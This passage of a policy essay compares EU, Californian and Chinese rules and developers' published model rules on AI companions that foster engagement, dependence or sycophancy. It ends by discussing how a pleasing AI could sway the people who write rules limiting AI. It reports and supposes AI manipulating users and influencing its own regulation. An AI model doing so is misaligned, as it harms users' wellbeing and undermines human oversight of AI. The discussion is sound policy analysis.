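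A speaker that wrecked people's health or finances would probably fall under the ban. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. A speaker that said only true things could also fall under it, since the Commission cites case law under which accurate information can mislead consumers through the way a seller presents it.

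The weaker harm would probably not be prohibited. A listener who stays for 42 minutes instead of 30 and gets little from the conversation has lost some time, and the Commission treats short-term, reversible effects as less significant unless they happen often. It also considers how many people are affected, so a small harm to millions might qualify. But it excludes lawful persuasion and wants authorities to read the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are high. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that the Commission's guidelines are non-binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

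Article 5(1)(b) gives more protection to people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Authorities don't have to show that the AI impaired these people's ability to make an informed decision, because the law assumes this ability is already limited. The Commission gives the example of a game that offers children personalised, unpredictable rewards so that they play compulsively. Loneliness doesn't qualify as a vulnerability here, since anyone may experience it. Exploiting a lonely person can still violate Article 5(1)(a), however.

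The law thus adjusts its demands to the weakness of the listener. If a speaker were far more capable than any human, ordinary adults might be in roughly the position children are in now. A legislature could then extend the easier standard of proof to everyone without defining which sentences are too interesting.

It would need time to do so. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its prohibitions applied from February 2025, and the rules for enforcing them only from August 2026. The first yearly review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared in May 2026. Most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list of prohibitions, partly because they had little experience applying it. The Commission searched for incidents only in reports up to the end of May 2025, a year before publication.

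Several participants in a consultation for the review raised addictive design, and AI companions were a recurring concern. The European Commission thought existing law covered the most harmful cases and decided to monitor both. Any change to Article 5 requires new legislation. By comparison, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update over two days.

The EU can act faster on some harms than on others. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. The changes include bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). Unlike people who find such pictures of themselves, people who talk to a companion for too long may not know at once that somebody has wronged them.

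### Rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet users' social needs and sustain a relationship. The operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. The operator must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

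These duties are easy to check but do little to limit the interesting speaker. An adult who knows the speaker is an AI gets no reminder, and a child who stays for 42 minutes never reaches the three-hour mark. An earlier version of the bill would have addressed the problem more directly. It required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed.

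China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published for comment in December 2025 required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, for adults as well as children. It also barred providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Providers of large services would have had to assess their safety and report to the authorities, producing evidence before anyone complained.

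A ban on a design goal restricts what the speaker aims for rather than what it says, so the ban doesn't need updating for each new trick. But companies seldom write down addiction as a goal. A company that rewards return visits can truthfully say it wants satisfied users, and an AI can learn to foster dependence without anyone intending it. The EU's ban on unintended effects covers this case better, although its threshold for harm is high.

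Developers' own rules have lower thresholds. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not flatter people or optimise for engagement or reliance, and should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about someone's wellbeing is. This requires Claude to follow the norm's purpose, and would rule out even the milder harm. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models, forbids them to be sycophantic or to steer users towards an agenda of their own, including by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts.

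Neither document requires the company to prove to an outsider that its models comply. Anthropic and OpenAI judge that themselves, and OpenAI's rules didn't prevent it from releasing the GPT-4o update. Critics can still judge a company against the rules it publishes. Those rules might also matter in law, since the Commission encourages providers to follow industry standards, and a company that ignored its own would find it harder to claim it had taken appropriate measures.

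### When the speaker can influence the rule

To revise these rules well, people have to judge how the speaker affects them, and the speaker can influence that judgement even without intending to. People who spend their evenings with an AI will talk to it about proposals to limit AI, and an AI that has learned to please them may agree when they call the proposals silly.

*Learning societal values from law* recommends that AI systems learn to follow the spirit of the law while humans make the law without significant help from AI. Zhi-Xuan would let AI systems propose revisions and point out conflicts between rules, but not put changes into effect. Both proposals leave the formal decision to humans, but AI could still influence it. Under Zhi-Xuan's proposal, AI systems could persuade the people who decide, and even under a ban on AI in law-making, legislators and voters could still consult chatbots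 at home.

AI's persuasive effects mostly fade within months, but this is less reassuring here than elsewhere. A vote can depend on what people believe on a single day, and the resulting rule may last for decades.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop RLHF, proposed a more general safeguard in a 2021 post. He wanted to separate deliberation, in which people work out what they want, from competition for wealth, power and safety. He feared that competition would push people towards whatever ideas spread most easily. Pausing competition while people think would mean halting any economic development that might give somebody an advantage later, so Christiano suggested that people let AI systems compete on their behalf and keep them safe. People could then deliberate at their own pace, and afterwards tell their AI systems how to use what the systems had gained.

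Christiano recognised that persuasion is the difficult case for this plan. People have to talk to deliberate, and talking gives them chances to manipulate one another. He thought people might agree to give up some kinds of manipulation, or form communities with their own agreements, but he expected the result to be messy and wished he had a better answer. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on these questions, replied that a sane civilisation would have many people studying how to define manipulation and enforce such agreements, but he thought almost nobody was doing so.

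They also disagreed about the stakes. Dai guessed that bad deliberation would lose more than half of the future's potential value, while Christiano guessed about 20%. Neither had much basis for his estimate. Dai also doubted that deliberation would go well without competition, because people may have learned to reason carefully only when carelessness had consequences for them. Christiano agreed that competition serves as a check and found the prospect of losing it scary.

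Communities already shield some decisions from outside influence on a small scale. France bans campaigning on the eve of an election and on polling day, and judges sometimes isolate jurors from the news. A community could likewise decide, before most of its members have met an AI, how long that AI may keep people talking. But its members would then know little about what they were regulating, and might forbid something they would have been right to enjoy.

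They could also test for the speaker's influence directly. Half of a group of volunteers, chosen at random, would give up the AI for a month, and then everyone would vote on the limit. If those who had given it up wanted a much stricter limit, that would be a reason to suspect that the AI was affecting the others' judgement. It wouldn't be proof, because after a month away people may have forgotten what they liked about it.
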